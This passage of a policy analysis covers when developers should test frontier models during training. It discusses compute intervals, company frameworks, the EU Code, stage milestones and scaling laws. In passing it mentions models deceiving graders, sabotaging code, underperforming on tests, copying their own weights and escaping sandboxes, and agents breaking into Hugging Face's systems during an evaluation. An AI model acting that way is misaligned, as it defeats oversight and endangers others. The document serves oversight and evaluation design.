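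| Halving the remaining compute | 36, 68, 84, 92, 96, 98 | 36 days, at the start | 1.02-fold |
| Six equally spaced tests | 14, 29, 43, 57, 71, 86 | about 14 days | 1.16-fold |

Counting back from the end of training gives the test timing intended in the draft, but places too many tests at the very end. If each test takes five days, the results from days 96 and 98 arrive too late to affect training, though they can still influence the release. The schedule also requires knowing in advance when the run will end. Developers sometimes extend a run that is going well, in which case all the late milestones will have come too early.

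Equal spacing works better under such changes if the developer sets the interval in FLOP rather than days. A schedule of one test every 7×10^25 FLOP still works if the run continues to day 130 or if the developer adds chips on day 50. With a test every two weeks, the added chips would mean much more training between tests. The main drawback of equal spacing is the staff time it requires. Six tests of five days each occupy the safety team for 30 days, and halving the interval would keep the team busy for most of the run.

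For a developer with a tested predecessor, the most defensible schedule probably starts around when the new model catches up with that predecessor and continues at equal intervals. Testing on days 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85 would take no more effort than the doubling schedule and never leave more than 15 days unchecked. A company without a tested predecessor has more reason to test early because it knows less about what its model can do.

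### The intervals in the companies' frameworks

Three large developers once published their own compute intervals for evaluations. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to evaluate models after every four-fold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools (quoted in the critical article *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for evaluations after every six-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

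Anthropic's original interval came with a safety margin. The changelog in its current policy mentions a "6× buffer" between a model and a dangerous level of capability. If a model is at least six-fold short of that level at one test and grows four-fold before the next, it is still short by a factor of at least 1.5. Without the buffer, the company would learn only that the model had reached the dangerous level at some point since the previous test.

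In October 2024 Anthropic kept the four-fold step but relaxed the rest. It replaced the three-month interval with "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements", because the shorter interval had forced teams to run evaluations more often but less thoroughly. It also dropped the fixed buffer, arguing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Even if that is true, the uncertainty is a reason to choose a large buffer.

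*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also objects to how this version decides when a comprehensive assessment is due. Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment to check whether six months had passed or a four-fold increase had occurred since the last comprehensive assessment, and would carry out a new one only if so. The article argues that, since "routinely" was undefined, a firm promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months would have been better.

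Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July, sets no compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks.

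These rules cover models in use, so they don't apply to a model that is still in training and that employees are not yet using, however much compute has gone into it. The entire hypothetical run could take place between two reports. Anthropic still uses effective compute to describe the pace of progress, as its footnote on the nine-fold scaleup shows, but no longer uses it to decide when to test. The company keeps separate documents for its legal duties, including a compliance framework for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other regulation. An interval could therefore exist in one of those documents without appearing in the main policy.

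In the second version of its framework, OpenAI dropped its two-fold interval and tied its assessments mainly to planned deployments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates that version to 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use, and from there to outside customers. In it, OpenAI also promises to test alignment during training.

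Google DeepMind removed its numbers in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025, and did not restore them in version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute dates to 22 September 2025.

| Developer | Early compute interval | Test days in the hypothetical run, counted from 10^25 FLOP | Early time interval | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four-fold (2023) | 2, 8, 32 | Three months | Risk Report every three to six months (July 2026) |
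| OpenAI | Two-fold (2023) | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | None | Safety review before each new stage (November 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Six-fold (2024) | 2, 12, 72 | Three months of fine-tuning progress | No fixed interval in version 3.0 (September 2025) |

All three companies have removed the compute multiple from their main frameworks, and only Anthropic still attaches a number of months to its reports. Anthropic's stated reason for its 2024 change concerned the time interval, and its changelog gives no reason for dropping the four-fold step. The shift towards reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation, since that stage adds comparatively few operations and a multiple of total compute is a poor measure of it. Less charitably, the companies may have dropped the multiple because a published number makes it easy to see when they have missed a test.

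*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) still uses compute intervals. It is a template for how a company might put the Code into practice, written by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Its imaginary developer runs lighter-touch evaluations each time effective compute doubles, after each post-training phase, before giving the model to new teams or equipping it with new tools, and when benchmark scores reveal new capabilities. The developer fully assesses its most capable model on the market at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a more capable successor is less than a month away.

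METR stresses that the template isn't its recommendation and may not fully comply with the Code. The template doesn't specify where the doublings start, and it has only a placeholder for the developer's justification of its trigger points. Justifying those points is the hard part, as the calculations for the 100-day run show. But combining doublings with other triggers is sensible, because the doublings guarantee some tests during pre-training and the other triggers cover changes that aren't reflected in training compute.

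### Advantages and failures of compute

The strongest argument for using training compute to set milestones is that a developer can estimate the total in advance. When it notifies the European Commission, it should report this estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. Anyone with the estimate and a list of milestones can work out how much of the run would go unchecked. Test scores don't allow this, because nobody knows in advance when a model will reach a given score.

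Compute is also easy to track and hard to fake. Developers already keep the log for engineering reasons, and it should roughly agree with chip numbers, running times and electricity bills. Poor prompting or deliberate underperformance by the model can make test results understate its abilities, but neither can hide how much compute was used to train it.

However, the number of training operations is a weak proxy for a model's abilities. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics" among the ways to protect the rules against circumvention, yet it also suggested compute intervals for its milestones. One could reply that this proxy was necessary because nothing better was available for scheduling tests in advance.

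A model's capabilities can improve substantially with very little additional training compute. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 difficult questions, chosen from about 59,000, with worked solutions by a stronger Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. By the Commission's hardware formula, assuming 50% utilisation, that is about 1.2×10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the threshold for systemic risk. The model's score on a 30-question American mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. When the researchers made it reason longer, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, it scored 17.

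This case combines better data, distillation and additional inference compute, none of which a compute milestone would have detected. But the test had only thirty questions, longer thinking accounted for a gain of just two, and competition mathematics isn't a dangerous ability in itself. Pre-training had also used several hundred thousand times as much compute as fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning may have brought out skills the model already had. That would support using compute as a rough measure of potential, but a safety team testing the model in the middle of pre-training would still have missed those skills.

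Additional inference compute poses a different problem because it can make the same weights more capable after training ends. A developer may find nothing alarming when it tests its model with a short thinking time on day 64, then sell a version with a hundred times as much thinking time. A developer that relies on training compute alone would therefore have to test the model with generous thinking time.

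Even during pre-training, testing at fixed intervals protects only against steady improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its safety argument that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". If an ability appears abruptly on day 70, the doubling schedule will miss it for the rest of the run, and equal spacing will catch it only at the next test. Shorter intervals reduce that delay but can't eliminate it.

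Compute milestones are weakest after pre-training. Suppose the hypothetical developer spends another 5×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning after day 100. That is five times the EU threshold but only 10% of the compute the model has already used. The total stays below the next doubling milestone of 6.4×10^26 FLOP, so the whole stage triggers no test. OpenAI's recent decisions suggest that this is a serious gap. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in August 2026 the company was applying tougher safeguards to the expansion of post-training and keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

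## Milestones set by development stage, access and tools

A developer can also tie a test to something it is about to do, such as starting reinforcement learning, giving the model internet access or letting 500 more employees use it. These milestones cover changes that a compute schedule misses, such as a short period of reinforcement learning or a new tool that requires no training. Their weakness is that the developer defines the stages, so it can merge two, stretch one over months or rename it. A stage milestone is reliable only if the Framework describes the triggering action precisely and limits how long training may continue without a test.

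### Between the stages of training

At the **end of pre-training**, the weights become the base from which the developer makes every later version. By then the model has acquired most of its factual knowledge, including chemistry and biology, so the main concern is that it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Theft is also a concern, because a thief could fine-tune the base model however they liked. A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so for a quick test, testers can put a few solved questions before the real one or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question. Both methods measure knowledge but show little about whether the model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

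Developers would learn more from testing a checkpoint if they fine-tuned a copy first. Fine-tuning can cost as little as it did in the s1 experiment, so a developer could do something similar for every checkpoint it tests. Testing the copy would give a rough preview of the next stage and weaken the industry's objection that tests before post-training are misleading.

A separate test **before supervised fine-tuning** is worthwhile only if a later data phase has changed the weights since pre-training ended. **After supervised fine-tuning**, people with no technical skill can ask the model for help in plain words, which raises the risk of misuse. If testers use the same questions before and after, the difference in results shows how far the earlier test understated the model's knowledge.

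Fine-tuning can also hide abilities, because the developer usually teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. The glossary of the final Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, counts versions with limited or no safeguards as part of the model. Testers should use such a version if there is one, because otherwise they measure how well the refusals work rather than what the model can do.

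**During reinforcement learning**, the model practises long tasks, so the most relevant risks become cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. Quick tests for cyberattack risk include hacking exercises in which a program checks whether the model has found a hidden file. The developer already has much of the evidence on loss of control, because training produces a large record of the model's work. Another model can search that record for attempts to deceive the grader or reach machines outside the exercise.

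**After reinforcement learning**, the developer has a model close to the version it will sall, and time for slower tests. Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations in a full assessment. A quick test at this stage mainly helps testers decide where to spend those days. It will probably miss an ability that emerges only after experts have spent a week improving the prompts and tools.

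### Before wider access, new tools or internal use

None of the next three milestones involves any change to the weights. A developer watching only compute or training loss would notice nothing.

**Before more staff get access**, the safety team should try to get past the refusals in the version those staff will use, and check who can copy the weights. The danger at this stage is that one of the new users misuses or leaks the model, so testing its knowledge of biology again would be pointless if the last results are still valid. Appendix 4.3 of the Code calls for limiting the number of people with direct, unprotected access to unreleased weights, and for reviewing permissions at least every six months. The hypothetical run is shorter than six months, so a developer that wants to be sure of a review during training has to review permissions each time it expands access.

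**Before the model gets tools or internet access**, testers should run the same tasks with and without them, because a model that can only describe an attack may be able to carry one out once it can run code. Testers can also leave fake passwords where the model will find them and see whether it uses them. They need an isolated copy of the internet for this, because a test on the real one would create the risk it is meant to measure.

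**Before internal use** of the model for real work, the developer needs to know whether it can speed up AI research considerably and whether it might sabotage the code it writes. One quick test would be to give the model programs with planted errors to review and count how many it reports. Better evidence comes from a pilot in which two or three teams use the model and the safety team reads their sessions. But a model that behaves well in a two-week pilot may behave differently once it has more permissions, so each major new permission should be a milestone too.

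The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory, so the commitment to proceed only if the risk is acceptable applies to internal use, even though internal use doesn't by itself require a full assessment. A company that has set no trigger point before internal use may have only old results for judging whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code is stricter once a model is on the market. Measure 7.6 lists further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute as examples of changes that may undermine the company's case that the risk is acceptable. If a change does undermine that case, the company must complete a full assessment before selling the changed version. Adding the same kind of tool a month before the first release requires only whatever test the company wrote into its Framework.

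### How much post-training adds

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that most language models once used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) dates the shift toward post-training to around September 2024, when developers found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. At the old ratio, tripling post-training compute adds only 2% to the total, so a developer that tests each time total training compute doubles could make several such improvements without a test.

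Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. It calls this figure a rough illustration based on limited data, and the effect varies by benchmark. But GPT-5 points in the same direction, because it was better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as programming and search, even though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute.

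Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance grows during reinforcement learning. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps they gave the model 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, let it try each one 16 times, and recorded the average pass rate. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

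R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B is the steepness. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

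This is encouraging for forecasting a model's abilities, but the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. It is unknown whether hacking or laboratory planning would follow such a smooth curve. The curve also holds only while the training recipe stays the same. Khatri and colleagues switched to more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, a change few developers would call a new development stage, and the estimated ceiling rose by about a sixth, from 0.52 to 0.61.

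Other work suggests that the base model partly determines how far reinforcement learning can go. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on more pre-training data tended to have a higher performance ceiling under reinforcement learning. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, which describes a programming model from the software company Cursor, reports that lower pre-training error led to better results after reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore use its test at the end of pre-training to forecast the results of reinforcement learning as well as to measure the base model.

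Some doubt that reinforcement learning makes models much more capable. *How well does RL scale?* argues that it scales "surprisingly poorly" and that most of its gains come from letting models think for longer, with much smaller gains when the length of the answer is fixed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to similar arguments by the philosopher Toby Ord, accepts that harder tasks need a lot of inference compute but adds that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. The dispute matters little for safety testing, because a model that can solve a criminal's problem is dangerous whether it does so by being cleverer or by thinking for an hour. But a test that allows only short answers could miss most of what reinforcement learning has added.

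Estimates of how much compute this stage uses vary widely. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. A year after R1-Zero, Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model. It said post-training had used more compute than pre-training the base model, so post-training made up over half of the total. This is the company's own claim about a specialised programming model, and the share may well be lower for the largest general models.

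### Dividing one long stage into checks

In the hypothetical run, the developer uses 5×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, 10% of what it used for pre-training. This would take 10 days at the pre-training speed, but chips are less efficient at reinforcement learning because they spend much of the time generating the model's attempts. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training. If they run at half the pre-training speed, the stage takes 20 days. If the developer followed Cursor and used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the stage would take 200 days at that slower speed, and testing the model only at the end would leave more than half a year of training unchecked.

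Equal intervals make sense for pre-training but work less well here. Suppose scores in the 20-day stage follow the S-shaped curve with B = 1 and reach half of the possible gain on day 5. The model then makes half of the stage's total improvement by the middle of day 4. If the developer tested on days 5, 10, 15 and 20, 62% of the improvement would come before the first test and only 6% between the last two. To test at each quarter of the improvement, the developer would have to choose days 1, 3, 7 and 20.

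These figures depend on the assumed curve, and a larger B would mean a slower start. The start is also the hardest part to predict, because Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits after finding that including them made the curves less stable. A five-day test is still too slow, because if the developer saves a checkpoint halfway through the improvement, the model will have made 78% of it by the time the results arrive.

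The obvious solution is to automate the tests and run them at least daily. Khatri and colleagues measured performance every 100 steps in a 7,400-step run, or about 74 times. A safety team could add a few hundred questions on hacking and biology to the same system at little cost. The team could then run slower tests with human experts whenever the automated scores rise faster than forecast.

A developer also has to decide what to count between checks. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides RL post-training compute into generating attempts, updating the weights and grading the attempts. With the same total compute, one developer might generate 64 attempts per problem and update the weights rarely, while another generates 8 and updates them often. Total FLOP would not show this difference, so it is better to set a maximum for both compute and weight updates, and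 to test the model when the run reaches either.

Some changes within the stage should trigger a test however little time has passed. The developer might add a new type of task, such as hacking exercises, or let the model write much longer answers. It might also replace the grader or give the model a new tool to practise with. After any of these changes, the model can learn something that no one would expect from its earlier scores.

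### Blurred stages

Stage milestones depend on one stage ending before another begins, but developers have good engineering reasons to avoid clean breaks. In the method that Khatri and colleagues recommend, some chips generate answers continuously while others update the model's weights. The first group receives each update as soon as it is ready and keeps generating, even in the middle of an answer. This process has no natural pause for a test, though the developer can still save a checkpoint at any time.

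Future training may not have separate stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual staged approach with a "unified" one, starting from the same pretrained models. On logic puzzles, the unified approach was more accurate with small and large training budgets, but the staged one was sometimes more accurate with medium budgets. These results may not carry over to a frontier model. If they did, a test that a Framework set for "before reinforcement learning" might never be required.

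Even when the stages are separate, developers choose how long each one lasts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens so that a fixed budget could be divided between the two stages, with reinforcement learning taking 20%, 50% or 80% of it. A test between the stages would come after 80% of the budget in the first case and after 20% in the last.

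A test at the end of pre-training can also miss repeated updates to the same base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and 18 months of progress came entirely from post-training. If this claim, which comes from industry analysts and not from OpenAI, is correct, such a test would have taken place only once for several generations of flagship models. Smaller companies also release successive versions built on other companies' models. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a new version made from the same checkpoint.

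Each update may look too small to justify a full assessment, even though ten of them together make a very different model. The developer should compare every version with the last one it fully assessed, not the one immediately before it. The same rule helps with merged checkpoints. A developer can train one copy of a model on programming and another on biology, then average their weights. Merging takes almost no compute and involves no training stage, but the merged model needs its own test because it may have an untested combination of both copies' skills.

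Developers also increasingly use their models internally to help train successors, by having them write training texts, program exercises or grade the successor's attempts. Under Measures 7.1 and 7.3 of the Code, a developer's report on a model must describe how it has used the model to develop others, and how it plans to use AI in the model's development over the following six months. This gives the AI Office a useful overview, but only at release. To catch problems earlier, the developer could set a milestone for each time a model takes over work on its successor that people used to do. It should then test both models, because a grader with a hidden flaw may pass that flaw on to the model it grades.

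### Avoiding a milestone by renaming a stage

Suppose the hypothetical developer's Framework requires a test "after post-training". To avoid a delay, the developer could call its reinforcement learning on programming tasks "continued pre-training", or declare that post-training will continue indefinitely, so that the test never comes due. Neither move would be obviously dishonest, since engineers use these terms loosely.

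Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company can't escape its duty to assess risks by giving a late checkpoint a new name. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the company or its contractors later do to the model, so different stages don't count as different models. The guidelines also mention thorough measures at regular intervals "and before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", which would be hard to reconcile with a post-training stage that never ends. But they don't specify the tests, so a company can follow the Commission's reading of the law and still arrange its stages to test very little.

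The Code's final text mentions "development stages" without defining them. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* depended less on such labels because its milestones covered fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or similar methods".

A developer that wanted to bind itself could define its milestones by actions instead of development stages. Its Framework could require a test before the first weight update based on graded attempts, before any merged model leaves the training cluster, and before anyone outside the research team uses a checkpoint. It could also require a test at least every 10 days or 2×10^25 FLOP, whichever comes first, whatever the company calls the work. The first three rules would cover sudden changes, and the limit would cover anything the developer failed to foresee. These rules would leave much less room for argument, though an engineer could still dispute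 what counts as a graded attempt.

### Harm before release

Testing at all these milestones takes time and money. The argument for doing it, rather than running one thorough assessment just before release, is that a model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could do damage itself while working or training.

The Code addresses all three possibilities. Commitment 6 requires protection against theft, and the glossary's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models as well as people. Appendix 4.4 calls for sandboxes, isolated computing environments that make it harder for a model to copy its own weights elsewhere. If a model gets its weights out, the company must report the incident to the AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved, even if the company hasn't released the model. In July 2026,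 during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The counterargument is that most harm requires deployment. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users offers far more opportunities for crime than a checkpoint that 200 researchers can access. Manipulating elections or large populations requires an audience. The legal version of this argument is that a systemic risk must, by definition, be able to spread along the value chain, and an unreleased model has no customers through which it could spread. The Hugging Face breach was alarming, but it fell far short of harm on the scale of the EU market.

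The reply is convincing for manipulation and for most misuse by the public, but much less so for theft, because stealing a model is a way of deploying it. The thief can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor nor recall the stolen copy. The legal version of the reply is also too broad. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if no systemic risk could exist before the model had customers. Loss of control does not depend on customers either, since an AI agent with access to a company's servers can copy itself or attack others without any outside user.

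The value of early testing therefore depends on the stage. In ordinary pre-training the model only predicts text and can't act, so theft is the main route to harm. Even theft matters little at first. Commitment 6 exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because no one would have reason to steal it. The exemption ends once a checkpoint overtakes the best open model, and the company needs a test to know when that happens. Few Frameworks would list this as a stage, but it is a good reason to set a milestone in the middle of pre-training.

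The case for testing early grows stronger during reinforcement learning, when the model starts to run programs and use tools. It is strongest before the company begins using the model internally and gives it real passwords and work. An assessment just before release would come too late to prevent two of the three kinds of harm, and might come too late to prevent theft as well. Stronger security would help, but the Code lets companies increase it in stages as the model becomes more capable, so a company that doesn't test during training can't tell which level it needs.

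## Milestones set by training loss and test scores

A developer can also tie milestones to measurements of the model itself, such as training loss or test scores. Training loss is already computed throughout pre-training. Tests take more work but measure potentially harmful abilities more directly. Both measurements reflect improvements in data and methods, which milestones based on compute don't capture, and neither depends on how the developer divides training into stages. But nobody knows in advance at what loss or score a model becomes dangerous, so these measurements are more useful for deciding when to investigate than for showing that a model is safe.

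### Training loss and the scaling law

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and the training loss is the average over many tokens. At a training loss of 1.78, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 17%. The loss can't fall to zero, because even an ideal predictor couldn't know whether "She put the cup on the" continues with "table" or "shelf".

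Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss due to its limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published estimates are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

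More compute reduces only the part of the loss above E, called the reducible loss. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, C = 6ND, and divides it between a larger model and more data so that the loss is as low as possible. At the best division αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, since otherwise shifting some compute from one to the other would help. The two terms therefore shrink in step, and combining this condition with C = 6ND gives

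L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Since 2^−0.154 is about 0.90, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss.

The fit contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and got E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the mistake arose because their fitting program had stopped too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later read 115 points off a figure in the same paper and also found an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one.

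This correction raises the rule of 10% per doubling only to about 12%. The value of E matters much more for a milestone. The table applies both sets of constants to the hypothetical 100-day run, assuming the run uses the same kind of text and tokens as the 2022 experiments. The predecessor in the table used 10^26 FLOP, the same training recipe and 20 tokens per parameter.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
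|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Fall in reducible loss per doubling of compute | 10% | 12% |
| Predicted loss on day 100 | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Day on which the loss matches the predecessor's | 31 | 23 |
| Day on which the loss reaches 1.80 | 37 | Never |

A developer that used the original constants and promised a full assessment when training loss reached 1.80 would expect to do it on day 37. If the later constants are right, the developer would never have to do the assessment, because even an ideal predictor could not reach a loss that low.

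### Turning a target loss into a milestone

The predecessor's final loss is the most sensible first target, because it is one of the few losses at which the developer knows what a model can do. The new run reaches 10^26 FLOP on day 20 but matches the predecessor's loss some days later. If the developer has improved the training recipe since the predecessor, the new run matches that loss earlier. The developer can see this directly from the loss, without the separate estimate that effective compute requires.

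After that, the developer could test each time the loss falls by a further fixed amount. It should state this amount as an absolute value, such as 0.005, because a step of "10% of the reducible loss" depends on the value of E. At a measured loss of 1.90, that 10% would be 0.021 with the original constants and 0.008 with the later ones. The steps have to be small because, by the original formula, the loss falls only from 1.793 to 1.780, less than 1%, in the second half of the run.

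To plan its staff's time, the developer wants to know roughly when training will reach each target. It trains a "ladder" of small models, fits the law to them and extrapolates. An accurate fit can require trying many settings, such as different learning rates, at each model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many settings they tried for each size. They saw no law with 4 settings and got an accurate one only with 256.

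The best forecasts of final training loss are accurate. Marin, an open project that trains language models, forecast the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run using 1/300 of that run's compute, and published the forecast beforehand. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. *Meta Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.018 for the team's forecasts of seven such runs, compared with 0.149 for a plain fit of the Chinchilla scaling law.

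Even these small errors in loss can shift the timing by weeks. If the hypothetical run's true loss is 0.2% below the forecast throughout, the run reaches day 100's forecast loss on day 82. If its loss is 0.018 below, it does so on day 41. The small models may also not determine which curve to extrapolate. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four published ladders for alternative curves that fitted the small models at least as well as the standard one. At 300 times the largest training compute, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

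A developer should therefore use the observed loss as the trigger, never the date it expected to reach that loss. It can also correct the forecast during the run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that developers can generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training, which here would be day 33.

### Learning rates, new data and reinforcement learning

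The Chinchilla law describes models that have finished training, but a milestone applies to a model still in training. Their losses differ mainly because of the **learning rate**, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually keep it high for much of the run and lower it towards the end, which makes the loss drop quickly. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses an existing analogy to explain why. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides of a river valley while slowly moving downstream. A lower rate lets them settle at the bottom, and the loss reflects how far downstream they have moved only once they have settled.

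The loss in the middle of a run therefore understates progress. If the hypothetical developer holds the learning rate constant until day 80 and then lowers it, several loss milestones may arrive within a few days of each other, leaving no time for a five-day test between them. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) gives an equation for forecasting the whole loss curve under learning-rate schedules that were not used to fit it. More directly, the developer can copy a checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate, and measure its loss. The copy is also better for testing dangerous abilities because it is closer to the model the developer would get by finishing the run that day.

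Changing the training data can change the loss without changing the model's ability. Code is repetitive, so training on a mixture with more code will often give a lower loss. The scaling law's constants also change with the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to C4, a collection of web text, and obtained exponents of about 0.353 and an E of about 1.87. Developers tend to change the data and lower the learning rate in the same final phase, so they can't easily tell which of the two caused a drop in loss.

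A developer can measure loss on a fixed set of texts that it keeps out of training. This guards against a low loss that comes only from memorising repeated documents. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared small models trained on repeated or paraphrased text and found that models with the same held-out loss did equally well on tests, however they had been trained. But the choice of held-out texts can change the conclusion. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared two training collections on a question-answering test, and the one that looked better at a given loss depended on whether that loss was measured on web text or on code. A developer worried about biology and hacking should keep separate held-out sets for each.

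Losses per token can't be compared after a change of **tokeniser**, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokeniser splits a 100-character sentence into 25 tokens, and the model has a loss of 1.80 on each, for a total of 45. A second model's tokeniser splits it into 20 tokens, with a loss of 2.25 on each, which also totals 45. The two models predict the sentence equally well, although the second has a 25% higher loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.45 for both.

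Reinforcement learning has no comparable loss. The number the training algorithm minimises depends on the model's own answers and their grades, so a lower value doesn't mean a more capable model. Loss on held-out text is no substitute, because a model that becomes much better at programming may predict ordinary web pages slightly worse.

The developer has to use success rates on tasks instead. Besides the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, researchers use a simpler one in which the success rate rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both curves fit the observed part of a run very well. In mathematics, the forecasts were highly reliable for up to twice the compute used in the fit, but they varied more in programming and planning. Programming and planning are closer than mathematics to the abilities behind cyberattacks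 and loss of control, so the forecasts are less reliable for the abilities a safety team most needs to predict.

### The debate over emergent abilities

A loss milestone is useful only if dangerous abilities develop along with the loss. Researchers began arguing about this in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If that were generally true, a smoothly falling loss would give no warning of dangerous abilities.

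Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. As its success rate per step rises steadily from 50% to 70%, 90% and 95%, its score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply, going from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 60%.

This is partly reassuring, because a safety team that scores each step will see the ability developing. But a criminal who needs all ten steps to work gets nothing from a model that manages seven, so the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of danger. The team should record both scores, using the score per step as a warning and the score for the complete task to judge how close the danger is.

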